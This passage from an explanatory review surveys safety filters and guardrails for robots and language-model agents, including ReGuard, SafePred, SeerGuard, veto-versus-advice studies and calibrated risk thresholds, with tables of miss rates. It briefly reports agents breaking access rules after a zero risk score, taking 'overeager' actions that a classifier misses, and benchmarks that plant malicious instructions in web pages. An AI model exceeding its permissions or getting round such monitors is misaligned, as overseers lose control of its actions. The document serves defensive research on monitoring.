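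Two other designs use safety labels to train an encoder to keep information about the block. The first adds the labels to the world model's training, and the resulting filter decided correctly in 10% of the pairs. The second leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the safety labels only, which raised the share of correct decisions to 86%.

To compare the designs fairly, Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration. They scored dangerous actions that were not in the filter's training data and set the threshold so that only about 2% of them would pass. This recovers a statistical guarantee for any learned filter, even a bad one. A new dangerous action has at most a 2% chance of passing, provided it comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A bad filter has to refuse more safe actions to meet this guarantee.

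| Representation | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions allowed | Dangerous actions allowed when the block is the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The guarantee holds on average over all hazards, most of which involved walls, which every filter could locate from the ball's position. For the hazard that the ordinary encoder had dropped, the miss rate was more than seven times the nominal 2%. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions, which may differ from those a planner proposes.

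No encoder can recover information the sensors never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a cooking robot can lack such information. A colour camera doesn't measure temperature, so the robot can't tell that a pan is overheating even as it happens. A spill is easy to see afterwards, but the robot can't predict it without knowing whether the bottle is full.

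### Stating the constraint in words

The filters described so far each enforce one failure set, fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the constraint at run time by providing an image of what to avoid. In August 2026, Tabbara and colleagues did the same with sentences such as "avoid the milk box".

The method feeds the camera images, the sentence stating the constraint and the robot's joint readings into the vision-language part of π0.5, an existing robot-control model, and averages the output into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Because the sentence is part of the input, the value function can rate the same scene differently under different constraints. When the filter rejects an action, it samples alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

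The researchers compared this with training a separate filter for each constraint, using 50 simulated scenes per task. With camera input, the results were:

| Task | Measure | No filter | Separate filters | Language-conditioned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Move a block | task completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wipe a surface | collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
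| Wipe a surface | dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stack three blocks | stack completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |

A single filter can apparently replace several, but neither version is close to reliable. The robot still hit a forbidden object in nearly half of the block-moving runs. In the wiping task, most of the collisions still happened, even though the filter prevented most of the wiping. The zeros for stacking result from the test's design, because the unfiltered controller always reached for a wrong block.

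Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter responds to the sentence or just avoids everything. They put two objects in a scene, named one as forbidden and drove the arm towards each in turn. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%, so the words made a large difference. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of that difference disappeared.

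Language was used only to describe the constraint. During training, the margin still came from the simulator, which has the position of every object. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could supply the margin from images, using 250 failures and 250 harmless scenes. The most accurate of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the failures, and GPT-5.5 detected 53%. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86% but also flagged 64% of the harmless scenes. If a model that misses almost half of the failures defined the failure set, the value function would learn to avoid only the failures that the model detects.

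### A guardrail for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to agents that read and write text. The paper first appeared in October 2025, then in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama 3.2, one billion parameters) fine-tuned to estimate the value function from text.

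ReGuard defines failure as an outcome in the world. Its margin in a shopping task is the budget minus the cart total, in dollars, and in a driving task it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The simulator supplies the margin during training, and the guardrail itself reads only a web page or a written description of the road. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) also does reachability analysis inside a language model, but its failure set consists of harmful responses, such as violent instructions.

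One cart from the shopping test shows why looking ahead matters. It holds seven items that cost $469.89 in total, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. The prices are $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An unguarded Llama 3.1 8B agent first removed the $68.50 item, then the $23.95 item, then the $14.47 item. Each removal looked like progress because it lowered the total. But after the third, the cheapest pair the agent could end up with cost $50.99, so it could no longer meet the budget even though it had two removals left. It checked out at $118.98. ReGuard kept the $16.99 and $23.95 items and finished at $40.94.

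### Token time and physical time

A robot's controller issues one command per step, but a language model writes its action one token at a time, and the environment doesn't change until the action is complete. Pandya and colleagues treat each token as an action during training. Every token except the last receives the current state's margin, and the last, a special end-of-text token, receives the margin of the state that the finished action leads to. They discount only at that last token, so that a longer action doesn't count as more time.

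The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and a model that could pick any of them to maximise safety would probably write gibberish. At each position, training therefore considers only the original model's most likely tokens, the smallest set that covers 90% of the probability. When in use, the guardrail adds its safety values to the original model's scores, which keeps the text fluent.

### Results in driving and shopping

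In the driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the only choice at each step is to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive the whole way:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
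| Model trained on a language-model judge's ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard used only a written description, yet it came within eight percentage points of a filter that has access to the true state. The most informative comparison is with the model trained on a judge's ratings. That model could have learned a good driving policy, but the ratings were based on guesses about consequences, whereas ReGuard learned from actual crashes. The low scores of the prompted models are less informative because those models date from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models may well drive better.

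The shopping results are much weaker evidence because they come from only eight starting carts. ReGuard got the cart under budget in seven of the eight cases (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o without any special training, while the model underlying ReGuard did so in five (62.5%).

### Overestimating the fallback

ReGuard's monitor has to predict whether the fallback policy can still keep the car safe after a proposed action. Pandya and colleagues tested these predictions by executing each proposed action and then handing control to the fallback. When the fallback succeeded, the monitor had approved the action in 99% of cases. When the fallback failed, the monitor had still approved the action in 44% of cases, a true-negative rate of 56%.

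The monitor's classification of which situations were still recoverable almost perfectly matched that of the filter that has access to the true state. But a situation counts as recoverable if a very good driver could avoid a crash, and ReGuard's fallback drives slightly worse than that, so it sometimes takes over in a situation that only a better driver could have handled.

The older kind of safety filter avoids this mistake because, before allowing each action, it simulates the same fallback that would take over. However, it needs an accurate simulator while the agent is running, whereas ReGuard needs one only for training. A designer could also make the monitor stricter, but it would then intervene more often.

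### Monitoring and recovering together

Most guardrails for language models only block. To compare the two approaches, Pandya and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on the driving task. It predicted whether the next state would be a crash and stopped the run if so. They used both guardrails to protect Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters.

The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. A real car would still be on the road after its software declined to answer. The guardrail got no more cars to the goal than the unguarded models did. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, including the two larger ones that it had not been built from.

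Giving the stop-only monitor a good fallback didn't substantially improve success. The researchers used the model that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but the monitor raised the alarm only when the next step would be a crash. At constant speed and with a limited turning rate, the car has to start turning well before that, so the fallback took over too late. The same monitor would have allowed the third removal from the shopping cart, since nothing goes wrong until checkout.

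ReGuard avoids most of this delay because it trains the monitor and the fallback together. The value that triggers an intervention estimates how well the fallback can do from the current state, so it turns negative while there is still time to steer, except when it is overestimated, as described above.

In a further test, the guardrail could only give advice. A Llama 3.1 model played a human driver who might ignore the advice, and ReGuard was given the correct steering direction to put into words. With its advice, the simulated driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a second simulated driver, who responded only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard adapted by stressing the danger and putting the direction in capitals. ReGuard gave advice in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. The margin measures only whether the car stays safe,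 so it does not favor accurate warnings over exaggerated ones.

### The need for a simulator that reports real outcomes

Pandya and colleagues say the main limitation is that training requires a simulator that reliably detects failures, which many settings lack. Training is also slow. The driving guardrail took 66 hours on one graphics processor, compared with one hour for the filter with access to the true state, and the shopping guardrail took 150 hours.

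Driving and shopping carts suit this method because software can compute the margin exactly. But in such cases, a simple rule can often prevent some of the same failures. For example, a gate that blocks checkout for any cart above $50 would need no training and would prevent all overspending. ReGuard is still useful in the experiment because checkout comes after a fixed number of steps, so someone has to choose the right items to remove before then.

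The harder cases have neither a simple rule nor a simulator. An agent's email to a client may lead to a cancelled contract weeks later, and no program can calculate that damage at the end of a training run. Learning from real emails would require causing such harm many times.

Recorded behaviour is one substitute for a simulator. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a filter that is built from an agent's logs, without training, and keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome within a bounded task below a chosen ceiling. However, relying on logs brings back the problems of missing records and thin data.

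The other substitute is to have a language model invent the outcomes. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), one language model simulates the result of each tool call, and another scores the agent's conduct for safety. Agents trained this way became much safer by that score. This works for any tool that can be described in words, but the score can miss harm that the first model fails to simulate. For example, if the agent deletes a folder that a nightly job needs and the first model simulates the job as still running, the agent gets a full safety score.

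## Using a language model to predict what an action will cause

Language models can also predict outcomes while an agent is working. Before each action, a guardrail sends a language model the current screen, the proposed action and the safety rules, and the model describes in words what will probably happen. The guardrail needs no simulator, transition probabilities or list of states, so it can run in any environment that can be described in text. In 2026, several teams built guardrails of this kind for agents that use websites, desktop computers and phones.

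### A few futures instead of all of them

A worst-case shield checks every reply in its model, but a language model describes one or a few likely outcomes. In the disk example, the language model might correctly predict that deleting the files will free the space and leave the backup in place, but miss the less likely reply that makes the shield block the deletion.

Generating more outcomes is a slow way to find rare harms. Even if the language model produced each outcome exactly as often as it really occurs, a set of 20 samples would miss an outcome with a probability of 1% 82% of the time. The model can also summarize the possible outcomes, and its summary may mention an unlikely danger, such as a lapsed cloud subscription, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

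*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines a definition from reachability analysis with this kind of prediction. It defines a state as unsafe if it is a failure or if failure is inevitable from it. A fine-tuned language model predicts whether the next state will be unsafe and which tools would make it so, and the system hides those tools from the agent. The definition takes every available action into account, but the system still relies on the model's prediction of whether a state meets it.

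The definition also has a gap. When outcomes are random, a state outside the unsafe set may have no risk-free action, contrary to the paper's claim that one always exists. Suppose restoring the files destroys the backup 1% of the time. State C, where only the backup is left, doesn't count as unsafe because failure isn't inevitable there. But every action in C carries some risk, so a filter that removed all risky tools would leave the agent with no tools.

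### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) describes a mistake observed in an agent operating a computer. The agent has to set up a Python project whose instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which is a separate Python installation for one project. To get the code running, the agent may change the version of Python that the whole system uses. This looks like a harmless upgrade, but package managers and other services depend on the old version, and repairing the damage can mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only whether the action looks safe now would probably allow it.

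SafePred works in three steps:

1. **Rules.** A language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. SafePred adds one general rule, that every action must serve the user's task.
2. **Prediction.** For each proposed action, a language model receives the task, a text version of the screen, up to seven earlier steps, the agent's plan and the rules. It describes the immediate change on the screen and then the long-term effect, such as whether the action is irreversible or will obstruct later steps. It also lists the rules that the action would break and gives a risk score.
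3. **Revision.** If the score exceeds a threshold (0.7 in the published examples), SafePred blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation and a suggestion. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

In one example, the agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The language model predicted that the agent would type "password" at the password prompt, so SafePred blocked the action, and the agent waited for the user to enter the real password. In another example, the agent kept reopening the same bookmark dialog without making progress. SafePred blocked this too and suggested looking in the bookmark manager. The dialog wasn't dangerous, so part of what SafePred does is help a struggling agent with its task.

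### Why SafePred doesn't simulate several steps

One could look further ahead by predicting the next screen, then the agent's next action, then the screen after that. Chen and colleagues avoid such rollouts for two reasons. First, the predicted state drifts from the real one as errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of the first ten steps right only 60% of the time. Second, an attacker can plant an instruction at any stage, including on a page the agent hasn't opened yet, and a rollout of limited length can't cover all these possibilities.

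SafePred therefore requests one summary of the long-term effects instead of a chain of predicted screens, which avoids the drift. But the summary can only be based on general knowledge, such as the fact that other programs often depend on the system's Python version, so it doesn't show what this particular computer will do ten steps later.

### SafePred's results

The SafePred experiments used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. The first benchmark, WASP, plants malicious instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages. The second, OS-Harm, uses desktop programs and covers both planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour. One baseline adds a general safety prompt, and another puts the safety rules into the agent's prompt. A third, HarmonyGuard, also used Qwen3-Max but checks the agent's output against the rules without predicting consequences.

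| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied with rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: complied with rules | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 97.6% safety is the compliance rate on WASP. SafePred did best in every column, but the WASP results provide little evidence about foresight, because Chen and colleagues classify all of WASP's attacks as short-term risks. A guardrail can catch most of them by recognising a suspicious instruction on the current screen.

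Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text or writing insecure code. The agent complied in 41 of these without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. When SafePred ran without long-term prediction, compliance was about 93%, the same as with no guardrail. This is consistent with the prediction being useful, but the difference is only three tasks. With the general safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 tasks but completed only one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks hardly represent delayed or cumulative harm.

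In a further test, several guardrails labelled each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. So prediction made SafePred only slightly better at recognising unsafe steps, and the large gain in completed tasks probably comes from the suggestions it sends to the agent.

The rules came from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so they covered the same kinds of harm as the tests. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per task and tripled the running time, making it about as slow as HarmonyGuard.

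### SeerGuard for phones

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a phone. It first screens the user's instruction and rejects it if it is openly harmful. Then, before each tap or swipe, an eight-billion-parameter model receives a screenshot and the proposed action. The model predicts in words what the next screen will be, labels the action as safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the label is "unsafe", the task ends. Yu and colleagues chose words over a generated image because safety usually depends on what a screen does, not on its exact appearance.

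They tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. The paper reports weighted combinations of several rates, from which one can calculate the rates themselves:

| Agent | High-risk tasks carried out | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 16% | 69% | 26% |
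| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 43% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) with SeerGuard | 13% | 34% | 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the high-risk actions, but the two stronger agents completed roughly a quarter fewer harmless tasks with it. SafePred lets its agent try again after a block, which may be why there was no such drop in its own tests.

Yu and colleagues also measured how well their model predicts the next screen. It answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about that screen correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for humans. It flagged 79% of the unsafe recorded phone sessions, but also about 40% of the safe ones.

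Predicting a screen and recognising danger are separate skills. When other researchers trained the same base model only to predict screens, the share of unsafe sessions it detected fell from 64% to 51%.

### Advice compared with a veto

Most tests of predictive guardrails compare an agent with the whole guardrail to one without it. If safety improves, it isn't clear whether the predictions were accurate or whether the agent used them. In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined these questions separately. They compared three settings:

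- no prediction;
- advice, where the agent may consult a predictor but can ignore it;
- a veto, where the guardrail checks the agent's actions and blocks those with too high a predicted risk until the agent proposes something acceptable.

The predictor followed SafePred's design, with one direct prediction and no rollout. In the main tests, the same model served as agent and predictor. On HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office workflows, the researchers scored safety by how well the agent respected limits on tools, data access and information flow. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

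| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

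The veto raised the safety score of all four agents, while advice raised it for two and lowered it for two. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, since Qwen's score without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs. However, advice also lowered Qwen's score when Gemini or DeepSeek V4 Flash made the predictions, and the drop was larger, at about five to six points.

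The veto increased the average number of tokens used on the digital tasks from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3. On IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, it increased token use by a factor of about 3.2.

The veto also helped less in the household tasks. The share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, but GLM's fell from 28% to 21%, and the other two agents' shares fell by less than two points. With advice, GPT-5.6 Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. It never consulted the predictor in these tasks, so the predictions can't have caused that drop, and a difference of five points on this benchmark may come from chance or from a change in the prompt.

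Advice had little effect on safety partly because agents often didn't request it. On the digital tasks, they consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. The action after a consultation usually differed from the one first proposed, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was 0% to 20%. In several recorded runs, the agent had already decided what to do and treated a risk score of zero as permission. One agent filed a compliance report after such a score, and the benchmark then recorded a violation of its access rules.

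Better predictions might not change this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Six of the nine models completed fewer tasks with the copy than without it, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved, by one or two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Agents got stuck in loops, planned for too long or misread the results. Requiring them to use the copy lowered success further. The study measured task success, not safety. A veto avoids these problems because the agent doesn't have to decide when to use the predictor.

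### Predicting risk several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions alone, using seven models and recorded runs. Each model received the history up to some point and the next proposed action, and had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in the office workflows and three in the household. In the direct version, the model assessed the later action immediately, while in the iterative version it first predicted the steps in between.

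Overall accuracy was often high even when a model missed many risky actions, because most actions are harmless. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, it is 92% accurate but misses eight risky actions. The important measure for a guardrail is recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags.

For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. With Qwen3.5-27B on the office workflows, recall was lower at every later step than at the first, regardless of the rules or version used. At the sixth action, with the full rules, the iterative version was more accurate than the direct one but had lower recall. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept its recall fairly stable in the direct version, and some of the other models' household results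 recovered at the third action.

The models also had to name the broken rule, and several did this less reliably at later steps. Giving them the full rules for the task could improve both recall and the choice of rule. In the household setting, some models had high accuracy but low recall when given only general safety guidance.

This test is harder than a guardrail's task. A model has to predict the agent's next four actions to judge whether the fifth will be risky. A guardrail only needs to determine whether the current action makes harm likely at some point. Reachability analysis checks whether the agent will still have a safe way to continue, so it doesn't need to predict the agent's choices. A language model could check this too, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test that.

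### Damaged and verified predictions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a prediction matters by damaging the predictions in the veto setting. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. Several of these changes left the safety score as high as before or higher. With unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

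The researchers conclude that safety can improve without the agent using the predictions properly. However, these four changes damaged only the text and kept the predictor's judgment of whether the action was risky, so the guardrail could still block the same actions. The results suggest that most of Qwen's safety gain comes from the veto, while the explanation helps it find another way to finish the task. For Gemini, by contrast, removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both scores.

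A fifth change reversed the judgment itself, so the guardrail blocked actions with a low predicted risk and allowed those with a high one. In a sixth test, the researchers replaced the prediction with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. The table gives the safety score followed by the completion score:

| Basis for the veto | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
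|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Real result from a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

A guardrail that is always wrong earned the highest safety scores, presumably because an agent that can do almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

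Real results improved Gemini's safety by ten points without reducing completion, but made almost no difference for the other two agents. All three still committed violations. One likely reason is that the copy shows only the effect of the current action, so it would not show the environment wiping a backup one step later.

One household run shows how a language model's lookahead can go wrong over several steps. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the core of the task. The guardrail allowed the pour, and the run failed its safety check.

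The strip was as dangerous as before, but the predictor gave a lower estimate of the risk because the task was important. A shield's decisions do not depend on the reward, so if no safe way to pour existed, it would keep blocking, and the agent would have to leave the mug empty.

### Why the studies disagree

The two lines of work agree more than the November study's title suggests. SafePred has a veto, and a SafePred-style veto made all four agents safer in the office workflows. The results differ most clearly on usefulness. SafePred greatly increased the number of completed tasks in its own tests, while the veto in the later study mostly left completion unchanged or reduced it.

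The choice of models may explain much of this. GPT-4o completed only 22% of the OS-Harm tasks on its own, so a stronger model's suggestions could improve its results a lot. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stronger model with a small predictor of eight billion parameters, completion rose only to 23%, even though they had trained the predictor on examples from OS-Harm. In the later study, the agents already scored above 80 for completion in the office workflows, and in most tests the same model served as both agent and adviser.

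The benchmarks also measure different things. In WASP, the danger is a planted instruction, which is often visible on the screen. In HarnessAudit, an agent can break a rule by reading a record that its role doesn't permit it to read, even when nothing on the screen looks suspicious. Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge each task as compliant or not, whereas HarnessAudit subtracts points for each violation.

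An outside test of SafePred gave much weaker results than the original. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless tasks. SafePred raised the safety rate from 19% to 42% but lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 94% to 67%. The researchers' own guardrail, which they trained on runs with labelled hazards, reached a safety rate of 73% and completed 90% of the harmless tasks. They had an interest in their own guardrail doing better, and may not have adapted SafePred's rules to the new tasks as carefully as its developers would have. *JANUS* (2026) also trains a model to predict unsafe outcomes from the first part of a run.

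None of the four agents in the November study was among the strongest models available at the time, and a stronger model might predict consequences better or make better use of advice. The test with real results gives some idea of how much more accurate one-step predictions could improve safety. Perfect knowledge of the next step raised Gemini's safety by ten points but did not improve safety for Qwen or GLM. To become safer, those two agents would need either a predictor that is reliable further ahead or a different way of using its predictions.

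## Setting the risk threshold and responding to a blocked action

SafePred blocks an action when its predicted risk exceeds 0.7, and every safeguard that tolerates some risk needs a similar threshold. The threshold usually applies to one action at a time, but the agent's owner cares about the risk of the whole task, which may take hundreds of actions.

### How small risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to failure with probability 0.1. The total probability of failure must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may choose B only once.

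The standard probabilistic shield allows B every time, just as it let the agent in the disk example keep waiting, because it assumes that the agent will choose A from then on. An agent that always chooses B fails with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,$$

more than three times the limit. The shield could forbid B altogether, but in an environment where every action carries some risk, that rule would leave the agent with nothing to do. It could also keep track of the risks the agent has already taken, as the risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does. Könighofer and colleagues chose not to do this because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

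Heck and colleagues took up this last option in May 2026. They first prove that when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce it without interfering with some agents that already comply. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe button and a button that causes certain failure, and the limit is a 50% chance of failure. An agent that would press the bad button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that leaves all such agents alone has to allow the bad button in both rooms, because in either room it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. It therefore also allows an agent that presses the bad button in both rooms and always fails.

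The researchers therefore propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't come up. It keeps a running total of the extra risk, weighting each action by the probability of reaching it. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1 and uses up the whole limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. This keeps a deterministic agent within the limit. In the two-room example, however, the optimistic shield allows both bad buttons. A pessimistic shield is safe because it assumes the worst about the other room, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a worst-case shield.

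A *saturated* shield fixes in advance which risky actions to allow, for example by allowing the bad button only in the left room. It can't allow anything more without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues build towards such a shield using a log of the agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add one recorded choice at a time. They keep each addition only if the most reckless agent the new shield would permit stays within the limit.

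This also works without a log. The online version blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on. It can't update during a run, because then it would approve the left button in runs that go left and the right button in runs that go right.

One test used a simulated delivery drone whose agent cared only about reward and failed 24% of the time without a shield. With a limit of 20%, the results were:

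| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of the agent's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0% | 21% |
| Probabilistic, without memory | 24% | nearly all |
| Built online | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |

The shields with memory used most of the permitted risk without exceeding it. They were also fast enough to use, running at least 700 checks per second on models of up to 87,000 states. But when an agent acted at random in the same environment, they allowed 72% of its actions, no more than the worst-case shield, presumably because a random agent rarely repeats a history exactly. A version that ignored the history allowed 81%. Shields with memory could have the same problem with a web agent, which rarely reads the same sequence of pages twice.

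### Missed violations and false alarms

A judge's errors add up in the same way. Suppose a fraction $q$ of an agent's actions are violations, and the judge misses each violation with probability $\beta$. If the steps are independent, then the probability that at least one violation gets through in $H$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H.$$

By Ray's formula, a judge that misses 0.1% of violations has a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 1,000 steps if every step is a violation. If one step in a hundred is a violation, the chance is about 1%. The judge's error rate is therefore a poor measure of overall safety unless we also know how often the agent attempts something forbidden.

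A stricter threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic and missed 17% of real "overeager" ones. At these rates, if one action in 1,000 were overeager, about five out of six blocked actions would be harmless. If an agent attempted four overeager actions, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 53%, assuming independent errors.

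Ray derives a rule for where to draw the line. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed action is a violation, $\lambda$ the weight given to a violation, and $w$ the cost of blocking a harmless action. The gate should block if

$$\lambda p - w(1-p) \geq \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the additional cost to expect later if the gate blocks the action instead of allowing it. If a violation counts 99 times as much as a false block and blocking has no later effects, the gate should block at a probability of 1% or more. If blocking also causes later trouble equivalent to nine false blocks, the threshold rises to 10%. So nobody can choose a sensible threshold without knowing what happens after a block.

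### Certifying a threshold

The rule needs a probability, but a judge's score isn't one. A score of 30 out of 100 doesn't mean that 30% of such actions are violations. Conformal calibration, which Mootz and colleagues used for latent filters, avoids this problem by setting the threshold from labelled examples. Ray's version for a target miss rate $\tau$ works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ violations and have the judge score them.
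2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute $(n+1)\tau$, round it down, and use the score at that position as the threshold. The gate blocks every action that scores at least this high. If the position is zero, it blocks everything.

With 99 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 gaps before, between and after their scores, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is at most 5%.

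The guarantee requires much more labelled data for long tasks. To keep the probability of any miss in 1,000 steps below 5%, we can divide the 5% equally among the steps, allowing each a miss rate of 0.00005. This works even if the errors are related, because the probability of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. But the threshold's position in the sorted list has to be at least one, which at this miss rate takes about 20,000 labelled violations. The threshold is then the lowest score among them, so the gate must catch every example. If the judge scores one of the 20,000 as completely harmless, the gate has to block almost everything.

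Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor of 1,000. Each recorded episode counts as one example, and its score is that of its lowest-scoring violation. A 5% target then requires only 19 episodes, however long they are. This method assumes that whole episodes are representative of future ones, which is a stronger assumption than that individual violations are representative. In both versions, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses violations more often than the target allows.

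In a simulation with a judge whose error rates were known exactly, Ray calibrated for a 5% risk over 20 steps, and 4.9% of episodes were unsafe. The results with real judges were much worse. Ray had 23 models score 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, and used half of the goals for calibration and half for testing, which left 17 or 18 violations in each half. Even with 18, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so every judge had to block everything at the 5% level. This would have happened with any judge, however good, but 19 violations in each half would have been enough to prevent it.

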